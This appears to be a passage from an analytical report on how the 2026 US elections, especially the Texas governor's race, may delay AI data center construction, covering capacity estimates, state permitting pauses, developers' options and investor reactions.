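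The same confusion may affect the most alarming estimate, Curi's statement that nearly two-thirds of 2028 capacity could face delays. Two-thirds of the national total would be about 41 gigawatts, which would mean that nearly all the capacity in the 13 states was at risk, even though three of them didn't elect a governor this year. Two-thirds of the 13 states' total would be 29 gigawatts, or 47% of the national total. That is close to Goldman's 45% and to the estimate in *AI Data Center Boom Set for Upheaval After US Election Rout* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, 2026) that half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter scrutiny. Curi doesn't show the calculation, but the lower figure seems more likely.

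All of these estimates add up capacity in states where the rules might change. GLJ Research instead asked which projects a pause in Texas would actually stop, and put the directly exposed capacity at roughly 13 gigawatts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays its breakdown from Bloomberg:

| Stage of the Texas project | What GLJ Research expects |
|---|---|
| Has power and permits, with construction under way | Continues |
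| Has power but no state environmental permits | Slips by 12 to 18 months |
| Has neither | Probably goes to Louisiana or Oklahoma, or never happens |

If all 13 gigawatts were due in 2028 and slipped by 12 to 18 months, the country would add about 49 gigawatts that year instead of 62. Most of the delayed capacity would open in 2029 or 2030. A delay is still expensive for a company that has borrowed to buy land or ordered chips that will soon be out of date, and some delayed projects will lose their financing.

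Companies also cancel projects. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that local opposition accompanied at least $260 billion of canceled data center investment in 2026. This does not establish that opposition caused the cancellations, and almost all of them must predate the vote because the article appeared on 8 November.

### What a Texas governor can stop

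Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused two kinds of approval for data centers. In August, he told the state's grid operator, ERCOT, and its electricity regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection and to approve no more connections until they had finished. In September, he halted approvals by the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which handles stormwater permits for construction and the air pollution permits that any site with gas turbines needs.

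The second pause did not stop all permitting. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) says that two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Some construction permits had cleared through an automated filing system. The commission then suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The effectiveness of a future pause will also depend on how carefully the agency applies it.

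On 13 November, ten days after Abbott lost the election, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities. The commission was issuing permits again within three days. One of the first was an air permit for the gas plant that will power SpaceX's data center at Starbase.

Abbott ended the pause earlier than his orders suggested. In a September letter, he told the commission to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had replies from 433 of 465 projects by November, but it doesn't plan to report its findings until 10 December. Regulators will discuss them a week later. The restart seems to cover only environmental permits. The August pause on grid connections may still be in force, and a data center with an air permit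 but no connection would have to generate its own power.

Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives on her first day. She can also choose which commissioners chair the environmental and utility commissions. She can nominate new commissioners only as seats open, and the state Senate must confirm them, so she will depend on Abbott's appointees for a while. Developers might also sue if an agency refuses to decide on an application that meets existing law.

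State Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican, has called for a special session to limit the governor's emergency powers before Hinojosa takes office, according to CadNews' *Hinojosa vows to protect Texas citizens from data centers*. Only a sitting governor can call a special session in Texas, so Abbott would have to agree.

Hinojosa said before the election that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits". According to Cailian Press, the investment bank Jefferies reads her plan as also covering new grid connections but exempting projects under construction. That exemption leaves some cases unclear. A company might have the stormwater permit it needs to put up a building but still need an air permit for its turbines. A company with every permit for one building would need new ones for a second.

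The legislature would have to pass the permanent changes she wants, including an end to the sales tax exemption, a ban on NDAs, union labor on projects and a say for communities over where data centers go. Repealing the exemption has the best prospects. According to Mesa, 23 of the 31 senators support a repeal bill, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance committee. Vikki Goodwin, the incoming lieutenant governor and a Democrat who also supports a pause, will control the Senate's agenda.

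The regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May, and new laws generally take effect on 1 September. SemiAnalysis estimated that a freeze would last about eight months if it ended with the session and nearly a year if it ended once the new rules were in place. Both estimates count from September 2026 and assume that nobody lifts Abbott's pause. A new pause starting on 19 January would last a little over four months if it ran until the end of the session, or a little over seven if it ran until the laws took effect.

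That difference matters because a hold of more than six months would cause long delays in Texas, Curi reports. Lawmakers could shorten the wait, since a Texas bill can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it. Jerry Revich, an analyst at Wells Fargo, said the election had turned a pause pending a review into one pending legislation.

Companies have about nine weeks between the restart and the inauguration to collect permits, but doing so carries some political risk. Analysts at TD Cowen wrote that Abbott's late permitting would probably harden Democrats' demands and make an early deal between Hinojosa and developers less likely.

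In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. Parekh writes that Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, favors a "conditional moratorium" that would allow projects that meet a list of requirements. Like a strict utility tariff, her approach could suit developers that can pay for their own grid upgrades.

### The options for building

Finishing approved sites is the easiest choice, and the one companies have signaled most clearly. OpenAI's finance chief said three days after the vote that its US expansion would continue. The Data Center Coalition says its members will keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). A photograph published with MacCarthy and Klaus's *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026) shows Amazon still building in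 New Florence, Missouri, on 9 November. The photograph is modest evidence, because few companies would abandon a half-built data center within a week and Missouri held none of the ballot measures.

GLJ Research expects some Texas projects to try Louisiana or Oklahoma, and Meta had already chosen Louisiana for its largest expansion in July. But a company that moves to another state usually has to start again with land, permits and a place in the queue for power. It may also face similar political opposition. A count by Data Center Watch, reported in 观察者网's *美媒预警：AI数据中心或将面临清算* (2026), found that 32 of the 34 winners in governors' races that the Associated Press had called supported tighter rules, including 12 who supported bans or pauses. In Virginia, which didn't elect a governor this year, legislators are working on a pause bill for the session that opens on 13 January.

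Moving to another Texas county wouldn't avoid a statewide pause. It might not avoid local opposition either, since 75% of Texas voters in an exit poll opposed a new data center in their own community. In Ohio, where the bans are local, a company could move a few miles to a town without a ban, but residents there could then petition for one.

A company could also build abroad. In 2025, before the vote, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, but the war in Iran has since made the Gulf a riskier place for expensive chips. American companies now have an advantage in parts of Asia because a new US rule requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). The rule also restricts service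 to Chinese companies, which dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, so some data center operators there may soon be looking for American tenants.

However, building abroad would weaken the companies' case at home. OpenAI and Amazon argue that the United States needs domestic data centers to stay ahead in AI.

The fourth option is to reuse existing buildings. Nvidia plans to respond to the data center backlash by retrofitting old telephone buildings belonging to the investment firm Apollo, according to a headline in The Information beside Vaughan's article. The buildings are probably those of Brightspeed, a phone company that Apollo formed from lines it bought in 2022. SpaceX's AI division has also looked at converting warehouses in Texas.

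Old telephone exchanges suit computers fairly well. They have fiber-optic cables, backup power and floors strong enough for heavy switching equipment, and neighbors are used to them. But they are small, and if a typical one could supply two megawatts, Nvidia would need 500 of them to match a one-gigawatt data center. Training the largest AI models requires many thousands of chips close together, so the exchanges would be of little use for that, but they could run models that answer questions from nearby users.

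The 25-megawatt limits that four Ohio towns passed wouldn't affect a two-megawatt site, but an outright ban might, depending on how the town defines a data center.

None of these examples clearly shows a company changing a project because of the election. By 5 December, no company appears to have announced that it had withdrawn, moved or redesigned one for that reason. Amazon's projects in Trenton and Sunbury seem the most likely to change first.

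### How investors read the results

Shares in Amazon, Google and Microsoft rose after the vote. Analysts told Reuters that a slowdown could ease worries about how much cash the largest companies are spending, and raise the value of data centers they already own or lease. If new approvals become scarce, a company with a working data center can charge more for it. J.P. Morgan's analysts said that higher hurdles for new projects would give approved ones "a significant advantage".

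The argument is sound but incomplete, because these companies also plan to grow. A restriction that makes Amazon's existing data centers more valuable also makes its next one harder to build, so it helps Amazon most against rivals that own fewer data centers.

OpenAI is more exposed because it depends heavily on data centers that other companies build for it. Baird, another investment bank, said pauses or construction delays could hurt companies including CoreWeave and OpenAI's partner Oracle.

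Several AI companies' shares fell sharply on 5 November. Tiarsmith reports that by 11:25 that morning Nebius was down 13.9%, CoreWeave 9.9% and SpaceX 7.4%, but cautions that one of the three falls had no clear link to the vote. The whole market was falling too, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies weighted toward technology, lost 5.5%. SpaceX did only about two percentage points worse than the index, and Nebius about eight, though the figures may not be from exactly the same time of day.

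President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory for the crash, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. Investors knew the main results on 4 November, and Reuters reported in a headline the next morning that the Nasdaq was falling after a "midterms-fueled surge". Data center shares did fall on 4 November, so investors may have welcomed the results in general but disliked them for that industry.

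MacCarthy and Klaus blame older doubts about whether AI will earn enough. On 14 October, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and bring in only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. CoreWeave's shares fell the following week. So AI shares were already in trouble before the vote. The vote could still have made this worse, because a year's delay does the most harm to a company that has borrowed heavily and is short of revenue.

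Comparing developers with more and less exposure to Texas would better separate the effect of the Texas result from that of doubts about AI revenue. Morgan Stanley lists Cipher Digital, MARA Holdings, SEI and Galaxy Digital as the most exposed, and Applied Digital and TeraWulf as less exposed. Doubts about AI revenue should have hurt both groups, so if the first group's shares fell much further on 4 and 5 November, the Texas result was probably part of the reason.

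Investors also disagree about how long the effects will last. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, and the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya both warned of delays. Gerstner said 10 to 15 gigawatts could be delayed, which would be 16% to 24% of the additions SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. GLJ's estimate for Texas falls within Gerstner's range.

Others expect building to become slower and more expensive but not to stop. The bond investor PIMCO expects longer waits for permits and more concessions from developers, even in states without a moratorium. Goldman expects short-term pauses in some states but little change in federal rules, because a new law would need support from both parties to pass the Senate and survive a presidential veto. Curi reports that most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently.
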